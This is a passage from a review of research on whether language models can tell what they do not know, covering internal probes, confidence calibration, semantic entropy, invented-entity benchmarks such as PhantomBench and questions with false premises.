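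The results for cities and people are weak evidence about particular facts, because each set asks only one kind of question and varies only the city or person. A signal of familiarity with that city or person could therefore produce the whole result. The researchers compared their direction with the question's text and with the model's stated confidence, but neither comparison measures popularity directly. In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The model got his year of birth wrong by ten years.

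A model's state at the end of a question contains a lot of information about popularity. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. In two open models, a probe at the last token of the prompt explained 62% and 59% of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), while the text of the title explained only 13%. Any probe trained at that token to predict accuracy could use this popularity information.

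The Olympic questions are a better test because the Games and most of the countries are familiar, and a correct answer depends on recalling the result of one particular event. The internal direction did worse on these questions than on those about cities or people in every model except the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. In that model it scored 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence and 0.57 for the question's text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the text did better than the internal direction. Some events are much more famous than others, so even the Llama 3.3 70B result may partly reflect popularity.

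### Detecting invented details in the answer

A missing fact may become easier to detect once the model starts to answer. If the model invents an unfamiliar name for Obama's dentist, a detector could flag that name without detecting that the fact was missing.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built detectors that could work in this way. They had models write long answers on subjects including famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled the names, dates and citations in each answer as supported or not. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from the model's activity at each token.

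In Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary probe separated hallucinated from supported details with an AUROC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the better detector caught about 70% of hallucinated ones, which the researchers consider too unreliable for practical use. In a test with short factual questions, substantially reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

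Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with measures of uncertainty, which don't control for popularity. The subject's popularity matters less here, because one answer about a famous person can contain both real and invented details. But the popularity of the details could still explain much of the result. The researchers counted a detail as hallucinated if the search found too little information about it, so some of the "hallucinated" details may be real but obscure.

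The probes also worked almost as well on text written by other models, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the model's own text. A detector therefore doesn't need access to the model that lacked the fact. A probe on another model that reads the answer can flag the same details, perhaps because they are unfamiliar to that model too.

The researchers say the main limitation of their approach is that many errors assert a false relationship between real entities. "Obama was born in Chicago," for example, contains no invented name to detect.

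### Hidden knowledge

Sometimes a model's internal activity favours the right answer even though the model never gives it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* (2025). To measure it, they collect possible answers to a question and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. For example, if a question has one correct answer and it outranks three of four incorrect ones, *K* is 0.75.

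The researchers computed *K* from two kinds of scores. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of each answer, or of the word "True" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct. The internal score came from a probe on the model's activity as it processed the question and a candidate answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average *K* than any external score.

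They tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score gave a higher *K* in all three models. The average relative increase was 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it and asking again would hardly help.

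The popularity of the answers might explain these rankings, but the subject's popularity can't, because all the candidates for a question concern the same subject. The researchers trained the probe on other questions of the same four kinds, so it could have learned that major record labels are more often correct than minor ones, or that real authors are more often correct than invented ones. A stricter test would use wrong candidates that are as well known as the right answer.

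Of these results, hidden knowledge is the best evidence that internal activity carries information about a particular fact. But the probe evaluates a proposed answer, which is different from detecting, before any answer is available, that the model has no answer. The probe also reveals facts the model has stored but can't produce, rather than facts it lacks.

### Recognising answers that a model can't recall

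Zhong and colleagues found a much larger gap between what a model can recall and what it can recognise. They first asked GPT-4o to name each paper's authors, and scored each answer by dividing the number of correct names by the number of different names in the true and generated lists combined. If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them and one other person, it scores 2/4, or 0.5.

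They then gave it four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to choose the right one. In the original test, the wrong lists contained random authors from the same field. In two harder versions, each wrong list usually differed from the true one by a single name, replaced with either another author from the field or someone who had worked with the paper's first author. The table shows the results, with the multiple-choice scores adjusted so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

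| Citations | Open recall | Choice among random lists | One author replaced | One author replaced by a collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 129–256 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| More than 4,096 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Both recall and recognition improve as citation counts rise, but recognition is far better at every citation level, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly the model's failure to retrieve knowledge it has.

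That conclusion is doubtful for the least-cited papers. The researchers also searched two large open collections of training text for each paper's title together with its first author, and found close to zero matches on average for papers with up to four citations. The search could have missed entries with different formatting, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data. Still, the model probably had not stored who wrote most of these papers.

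The model could do well without having stored them. Like people in tests of the feeling of knowing, it can eliminate wrong options. Real co-authors often share a speciality or a country, while a random list may look like an unlikely team. Replacing one author could create another clue. If each wrong list replaces a different author, the true list is the one that has the most in common with the others:

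- Novak, Lindqvist, Moreau
- Novak, Lindqvist, Tanaka
- Novak, Okafor, Moreau
- Petrov, Lindqvist, Moreau

Anyone could pick the first list here without knowing what the paper was about. Papers with one author don't have this clue, so their results would be more informative if reported separately. Showing the four lists without the title would be a simple control, because any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the lists themselves.

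Calderon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. Models answered reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, less accurately than direct ones. But they did no worse on reverse questions when choosing from four options. Since the direct and reverse questions concern the same facts, the difference in recall is hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

### The fixed-entity test

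The most direct way to rule out popularity is to hold the entity fixed and vary only the relation, the kind of fact being asked for. Researchers would choose familiar people and ask a dozen questions about each, including some the model can answer and some it can't. They would record the model's activity at the end of each question, before it answers. Then they would check whether a probe trained on questions about other people gives higher scores to the questions the model can answer than to those it can't about the same person.

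This last step matters because a detector that registers only fame can still have a high overall AUROC. Suppose a model correctly answers nine of ten questions about a famous actor and one of ten about an obscure one. The detector gives every question about the famous actor the same high score and every question about the obscure actor the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a correctly answered question and a missed one, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on 18. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. For either actor alone, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50.

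Models have learned many people's birthplaces but few of their mothers' names, so a probe could also succeed by distinguishing difficult relations from easy ones. To prevent this, researchers could pair people so that the model has learned the birthplace but not the mother's name of one, and the reverse for the other. A detector that only adds the person's familiarity to the relation's difficulty would rank the two facts in the same order for both people, so it would be right about one person and wrong about the other. To do better than chance, it would have to use information about the combination of person and relation.

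Even then, the probe might detect only whether the model was about to recall the answer. To isolate missing facts, researchers could find two facts about each familiar person that the model lacks, choose one at random, and train the model on it. The person would be equally familiar in both questions, and the random choice would balance the relations. The crucial comparison would be between facts the model had learned but failed to recall and facts it had never seen. Researchers could confirm that the model had stored the learned facts by giving it the original context, as Calderon and colleagues did. However, a model may store facts from a short period of extra training differently from those it learned in pretraining.

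The experiments on familiar people don't settle what this test would find. Cheang and colleagues' probe detected some associated hallucinations, but it compared questions about different people. Brzezinka's comparison of right and wrong answers about famous athletes was inconclusive. If a probe could separate facts the model failed to recall from facts it had never seen, the model would have something like the monitor that Hart proposed for human memory. A probe that could predict only which answers the model was about to produce would be detecting something closer to accessibility.

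## Whether a model's confidence separates the two kinds of not knowing

Confidence is easier to measure than internal activity. Researchers can estimate it from the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among several sampled answers, or a confidence rating that the model gives when prompted.

An ideal confidence score would be near zero for both kinds of ignorance, so it would not separate them. A model has almost no chance of correctly naming Barack Obama's first dentist, and no chance of naming the birthplace of Wilson Brown, an invented person. A score that is low for one question and high for the other fails to detect one kind of ignorance.

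### Predicting whether one knows an answer

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied models with up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

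For open questions, the researchers used two other measures. To get P(True), they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". This worked better when they also showed the model several of its other answers to the same question. To get P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained an addition to the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its sampled answers would be right. After training on trivia, P(IK) could still somewhat distinguish the mathematics, coding and story-completion questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on these kinds of questions.

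Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(IK) might learn which questions are hard in general rather than what a particular model knows. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This result doesn't rule out familiarity as the explanation, because models trained on different text will also be familiar with different people.

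### What later training does to calibration

The chat models most people use are further trained to follow instructions, which tends to worsen their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured this effect in six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the models' answers into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The result, called the expected calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

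On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13. Putting the questions in a chat format added nearly 3 points of calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar loss of calibration in their own models and largely corrected it by rescaling the probabilities. Rescaling can make a model less confident overall, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

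Part of the overconfidence depends on the answer being presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence was lower when they presented the same answer as the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal ratings such as "very high".

Stated percentages were especially poorly calibrated. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three in four options were wrong, and a model that always replied "90%" would have a calibration error of 0.65. In the chat format, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B both had an error of 0.68, which suggests that they gave nearly every option a high percentage. With P(True), their errors were 0.19 and 0.32, respectively.

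### How good calibration can hide a blind spot

Even perfect calibration would not guarantee that confidence detects missing facts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about familiar people and half about unfamiliar ones:

| Subject | Questions | Confidence in every answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar people | 500 | 70% | 350 | 150 |
| Unfamiliar people | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |

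The calibration error is zero, because 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, and so are 10% of those given with 10%. The ranking also looks good, with an AUROC of 0.81. Yet the model's confidence can't separate right from wrong answers about familiar people, since all those answers have the same score. Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. Answer probability did no better than chance at detecting associated hallucinations but detected unassociated ones well.

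Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model that answers two equally large groups of questions with 60% confidence is well calibrated overall if it gets 90% of one group and 30% of the other right, even though its confidence is wrong for both groups. A small group of questions also has little effect on the overall calibration error. If 2% of the questions are about invented entities and the model answers them all with 70% confidence, those answers can add at most 0.014 to the error. Most trivia tests contain no questions about invented entities.

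### Token probability and the two mountains

Token probability can also fail to reveal that an entity is invented. *Contrastive Projection* reports that Phi-2 had similar entropy when predicting the heights of Mount Cook (2.14) and the invented Mount Silverhorn (2.36). Its entropy for Mount Everest was 1.23, so the two real mountains differed about four times as much as Mount Cook and Mount Silverhorn did.

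The prompts probably explain some of this. Both described the mountain as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps, which narrows the plausible heights even if the model was never trained on the name. Prompts about what a person had invented or discovered leave far more possible answers, and there entropy did separate the two groups, ranging from 1.5 to 2.5 for real people such as Nikola Tesla and from 3.4 to 6.3 for fictional ones. Entropy therefore depends on how much the prompt restricts the answer as well as on what the model has stored.

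Phi-2's internal activity did distinguish the mountains. When the author subtracted one prompt's vector from the other's and converted the difference into words, Mount Cook's side gave "volcano" and "climbers", while Mount Silverhorn's gave only round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. The author chose the published cases from several hundred readings, so they show that entropy can fail in this way but not how often. The entropy also covers only the next token, so it would miss any uncertainty about the later digits of the height.

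### Agreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several answers differ, avoids that last problem because it uses whole answers. Brzezinka calculated it from five answers about each of his famous, obscure and fabricated athletes, so the highest possible value was 1.61.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, famous against fabricated | AUROC, famous against obscure | Average entropy, famous | Average entropy, obscure | Average entropy, fabricated |
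|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| 11 billion | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

In all four models, answers about fabricated athletes agreed with each other more than answers about obscure real ones. The gap was smallest in the smallest model. In the largest, the average for fabricated athletes was close to what three matching answers out of five would give (0.95), and the average for obscure real ones was close to what two out of five would give (1.33). By this measure, the models seemed to know more about the fabricated athletes than the obscure real ones. One possible reason is that a name like "Roman Lewandowicz" resembles a famous footballer's, so the models keep giving answers related to football.

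Brzezinka also used semantic entropy to predict which athletes a model would describe incorrectly. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 in the largest model, but this is no evidence that semantic entropy detects missing facts about familiar people, because a score that only separated famous athletes from the rest could do as well. The largest model described 19 of the 42 famous athletes fully correctly by the strict standard. If all its answers about the obscure and fabricated athletes count as wrong, a score that gave all the famous athletes one value and all the others a higher one would reach 0.89. Brzezinka contrasts the 0.87 with the weak results for the spread of internal activity, but those came from the famous athletes alone, while the 0.87 covers all 126.

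His second study comes closer to a fair comparison because it reports errors about real entities separately. The table gives AUROCs for the entropy of the answer's first token, semantic entropy, and a probe on the model's activity before it answers.

| Model | Real against fabricated: first token | Real against fabricated: semantic | Real against fabricated: probe | Errors about real entities: first token | Errors about real entities: semantic | Errors about real entities: probe |
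|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy was the most consistent predictor of errors but a poor detector of invented names, doing no better than chance in two models. These models have learned so little about most of the real entities that their answers probably vary as much for those as for invented ones. Gemma's error figures are unreliable because the judge marked about 88% of its refusals as correct, and Qwen3's are based on only seven correctly described entities.

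The errors in Brzezinka's second study are not all missing facts about familiar entities either. A model's answers about celebrities are more accurate and more consistent than those about obscure people, so popularity could account for much of semantic entropy's score, as it could for the probe's. Agreement was much less useful when Cheang and colleagues tested it on associated hallucinations specifically.

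### The yes-or-no feeling of knowing

In November 2026, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* tested a judgment that a model makes before it answers. The researchers asked the model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated the score *J* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the probabilities of the two replies. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the score is 0.75.

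To locate the judgment, they corrupted the subject of the question, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and checked when the judgment recovered. In Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 questions, restoring activity had the largest effect at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six wordings they tried. We would expect a late peak if the model recalled first and judged afterwards. But the model has to produce "yes" or "no" at the end of the prompt, and Geva and colleagues found that ordinary answers also emerge at that position in late layers. We therefore can't tell from the location alone whether the judgment uses the result of recall or just the familiarity of the subject.

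#### Teaching the model new facts

If a model could directly detect which answers it had stored, its judgment of what it knows should stay as accurate when it learns new ones. Researchers fine-tuned seven models on factual questions. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 percentage points in all seven, but the AUROC of the yes-or-no score fell in six. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.74 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The other five fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, and two of those were already near chance before fine-tuning.

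A heavier round of training on 5,000 trivia questions had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46, and the model classified nearly every question as answerable. Its accuracy on other trivia questions also fell, from 67% to 55%.

An experiment with fewer side effects changed 200 facts by editing the model's parameters directly. Accuracy on those facts rose from 4% to 64%, while accuracy on other questions hardly changed. The AUROC for the edited facts fell from 0.59 to 0.55. The model could now give many of the new answers, but it was no better at judging which ones it could give.

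#### Wrong answers that agree

The researchers sampled 16 answers from the model to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 for which all 16 were wrong. They then grouped these questions by the share of answers that gave the most common wrong answer.

| Share giving the same wrong answer | Questions | Average yes-or-no score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 840 | 0.41 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.49 |
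| 40–60% | 71 | 0.57 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.59 |
| 80–100% | 31 | 0.81 |

The confidence score nearly doubled from the first group to the last, although the model was never right in either. Koriat's accessibility account would predict this rise, which resembles the confidence his students gained from letters they recalled incorrectly.

The comparison is limited because agreement explains only a small part of the variation in the score (a rank correlation of 0.24), and the group with the highest agreement has only 31 questions. The answer keys for some of these may be wrong, since a model that gives the same answer 16 times and is marked wrong each time is occasionally right. If consistent wrong answers are more common for well-known subjects, familiarity with the subject (cue familiarity) could also raise the score, regardless of the answers.

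The researchers add a more basic caveat. They had specially trained the model to make the judgment they tested here, and they did not run the same analysis on a matched model without that training. The result therefore can't show whether ordinary models are sensitive to such cues or whether this one became sensitive through training.

#### Adding context to the question

A second experiment changed the information available to the model instead of relying on what the model recalled. The researchers put a short text before each of 1,460 questions, excluding any text that contained the right answer.

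| Text before the question | Average yes-or-no score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 40% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest score and the lowest accuracy. With unrelated words, the score was more than two-thirds lower and accuracy was slightly higher. The judgment depended on whether relevant material was present, and hardly at all on whether that material helped.

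This doesn't distinguish accessibility from cue familiarity, because related text both supplies material and repeats the topic of the question. The model may also have treated the false sentences as reliable. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when they gave a model relevant documents, which is sensible when the documents are accurate. The caveat about special training also applies to this experiment.

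### Training models to report what they know

A model's judgment of whether it knows an answer doesn't automatically keep up with what it learns, so researchers have tried to train that judgment. The method in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* trains it on the same questions at several stages of learning, so that the right reply changes from "no" to "yes" as the model acquires an answer. This and a further stage of training raised the AUROC on new trivia questions to 0.81. An existing method did equally well on the original model, so the main benefit is keeping the judgment accurate after the model has learned something.

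The simplest way to score such training can be misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. The simplest score is how often its "yes" or "no" matches whether it answered correctly, so a model that gets 90% of the questions right can score 90% by replying "yes" every time.

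They therefore use a measure from psychology called *d′*. To calculate it, they take the share of "yes" replies on questions the model got right and the share on questions it got wrong, convert both to positions on a normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. A model that replies "yes" equally often in both cases scores zero. The table shows three commercial models from late 2025, with the two shares calculated from the paper's percentages.

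| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" or "no" matched the outcome | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 91% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports of whether it knew an answer best matched the outcome, but they were the worst at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It reported knowing the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that mistake less often, but it also reported not knowing the answer to many questions that it could answer correctly.

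Park and colleagues improve smaller open models by making many copies of each model with small random changes to its parameters. They test each copy on both questions and shift the model towards the copies that score well. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a matching judgment, so it gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly and then saying it doesn't know. In the five models tested, *d′* started between 0.04 and 0.64 and rose to about 0.9 or 1.0. The training also helped in a format it had not used, where the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

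#### A test on invented facts

The models' self-reports might still reflect familiarity. To rule this out, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the questions and answers in a dataset about invented events, then trained its self-reports only on ordinary trivia. On the invented events, *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They argue that familiarity can't explain the increase, because the model could not have encountered the events before.

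However, the teaching made half of the questions familiar. The model got about 50% right, which suggests that the test included both halves. If so, the questions it could answer were mostly ones it had already seen, and it could have picked them out by recognising their wording. Schunn and colleagues avoided this problem in people by showing them arithmetic problems without letting them work out the answers. An equivalent test for the model would be to train it on some of the questions without their answers and see whether it then claims to know them.

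The experiment may still provide evidence about missing facts. If the questions in both halves were about the same events, familiarity with an event would not show which questions the model could answer. The model's judgment would have to depend on the particular question, through its wording or the model's access to the answer.

### Confidence stated as a number

Users can't easily see token probabilities, but they can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) did this with short factual questions and found that models from several families consistently reported high confidence in wrong answers. When a model declined to answer or said it didn't know, the percentage was almost always near zero. The percentage therefore added little to what the reply already showed.

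*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four model families, stated confidence tended to be higher for fabrications than for correct answers. The AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence still carried some information, since reversing the scores would give 0.64 to 0.72. But this finding conflicts with the above-chance results for yes-or-no judgments, so the way researchers ask for confidence and choose the questions may matter a great deal.

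*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared the probabilities of GPT-2 XL, an old model trained only to predict text, with the doubt it expressed. The model's perplexity, which is higher when it assigns a text lower probability, was 2.5 times as high for fabricated history as for real history. But on a separate set of questions, it used phrases such as "perhaps" or "not sure" no more often for unfamiliar material than for familiar material. This is unsurprising in a model that learned to imitate confident prose, and it doesn't show how a modern assistant would behave.

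It is hard to find a 2026 study that asks models for a percentage and reports the results separately for invented entities and for missing facts about familiar ones. Researchers could easily run this comparison on any commercial model by asking how confident it is about Obama's birthplace, his first dentist, Brenda Johnston's birthplace and Wilson Brown's, with many questions of each type. Questions like the one about the dentist would be the most informative, because they would help show whether a familiar name alone raises stated confidence.

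## How models respond to invented and nearly familiar names

The question "In which city was the basketball player Wilson Brown born?" presupposes that such a player exists. Users who misremember a name will usually ask this way, because they have no reason to doubt it. A model that replies with an invented city may have failed to detect that the name is unfamiliar, or may have detected this and answered anyway. Asking different questions about the same name helps distinguish these explanations.

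### Building a benchmark of things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench from 17 collections of real names and terms. It contains 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented entities. To invent a term, they replaced half the words of a real one with words from other terms or with blends of fragments. "Entermolecule", for example, combines "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent an entity, they joined a phrase that appears in many names of one kind, such as "Battle for", to a rarer phrase from names of the same kind, such as "Wagner". They then searched their corpus for each invented term and entity in four capitalisation styles and discarded any that appeared.

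Nearly half of the concepts are medical terms, and the entities are events, creative works and places rather than people, so the results may not apply to names like Wilson Brown. Two English speakers found the invented entities as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific. A name such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" could be mistaken for a garbled version of a real conference's name, so a model that accepts it makes a milder mistake than one that accepts a completely new word.

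### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it means

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and all other replies counted as hallucinations. Across six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant. Averaged over all the questions, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%.

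The table shows hallucination rates for some of these models and three others, on smaller samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,000 entities.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
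| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-OSS 20B rejected about 96% of the invented terms when asked directly whether they were real, yet explained the meaning of more than half of them. This is good evidence that models register ignorance but answer anyway. It is weaker evidence that the model can tell what exists, because a model that replied "no" about everything unfamiliar would also do well on the direct question. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved the same way with invented terms but not with invented entities. It accepted 29.3% of the entities as real and described about as many, so these errors seem to begin when the model misjudges whether the entity exists.

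Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presumes that the thing exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because asking when a term originated also presumes that it exists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on only 2.3% of those questions. The name probably matters too. Anyone can guess a plausible meaning from the words in "pericline circuit", but not a date. Event names often include a place, as in the invented "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", which may be why GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated on 80% of the questions about where entities were located or took place.

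The scoring also makes some models look more careful than they are. A reply that a term has no specific date of origin counts as an abstention, although it treats the term as real.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations generally became less common as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then more common at 32 billion. For questions about where an entity was located, the rate fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B was slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter model at rejecting invented terms when asked directly (error rates of 10.9% and 14.3%), but it explained the meaning of about twice as many (51% against 26%). A larger model may have more related material to build an answer from.

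Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral hallucinated more often than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM on invented legal terms (90% against 64%). In people, by contrast, real expertise modestly reduces how often they claim to know invented terms.

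Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hallucinate more than other models. But they didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences in training could be responsible. In GPT-OSS 20B, raising the reasoning level from low to medium reduced hallucinations about the meaning of terms from 55% to 41%. This comparison is also imperfect because it excludes replies that ran past the length limit, which happened often at the higher levels.

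*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) compared reasoning settings within the same models. The researchers asked about claims that were not wholly true and varied how strongly the wording presupposed each claim, from level 0 to level 4. The table shows factual accuracy.

| Model and setting | Weakest presupposition | Strongest presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, no reasoning | 74.7% | 36.5% |
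| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8% | 29.6% |

In both models, reasoning helped more at the strongest level than at the weakest, but accuracy still fell. These results and those for GPT-OSS 20B on PhantomBench suggest that reasoning itself makes a model less likely to accept a false premise, even though reasoning models did poorly as a group.

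### How models decline

The PhantomBench result most relevant to the two kinds of ignorance concerns replies in which models abstained. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with common real ones (at least 500 appearances in the corpus) and rare real ones (no more than 15). They sorted abstentions into five kinds, including expressions of uncertainty, requests for context, and replies in which the model declined to give the detail but presumed the concept existed.

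When models declined to answer a question, they more often treated the concept as real if it was common than if it was rare or invented. Most models gave much the same mixture of replies for rare concepts as for invented ones. How a model refuses therefore depends partly on how familiar the concept is. The difference is in the right direction, since a model that can't name Barack Obama's first dentist should still treat Obama as real.

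This doesn't show that models detect missing facts about common concepts, because some questions in the benchmark make little sense for a real term. A model can sensibly decline to say where nuclear chemistry "took place", for example, without lacking any fact. Models also treat rare and invented concepts similarly, so their replies give users little help in deciding whether a concept is obscure or doesn't exist. Brzezinka's probes had similar trouble separating obscure athletes from fabricated ones.

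Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in future tests. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.76, compared with 0.32 for invented and common ones. The high correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, because it would be perfect even if models abstained half as often for rare concepts as for invented ones in every combination.

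#### Caution and selectivity

The three models that declined the most questions about invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more questions about common concepts, so some of their success comes from a general tendency to decline.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that such caution can reduce errors on questions about real entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama declined 31.2% and was wrong about 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and was wrong about 58.7%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which the researchers consider too many to be useful.

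GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of the questions in the same benchmark, although at low reasoning effort it had explained most of PhantomBench's invented terms. How often a model declines in one test evidently does not reliably predict how it will behave in another.

A reply that declines to answer can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, some of the claims were false or concerned something else that doesn't exist.

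### False premises about familiar things

A question can have a false premise even when every name in it is famous. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) gives an example from an existing benchmark: "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Detecting unfamiliar names doesn't help here, because the model has to notice that the relationship is false.

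*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this with questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, where about a quarter of questions rest on a false premise. Models answered 500 sound questions and 500 with a false premise equally fluently. When asked outright whether a question was sound, they gave answers that separated the two groups with AUROCs of only 0.43 to 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84. A signal from the models' internal activity did better, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7. The same approach had reached 0.97 to 0.99 on an older benchmark, but mostly because that benchmark's answerable and unanswerable questions differed in style and vocabulary.

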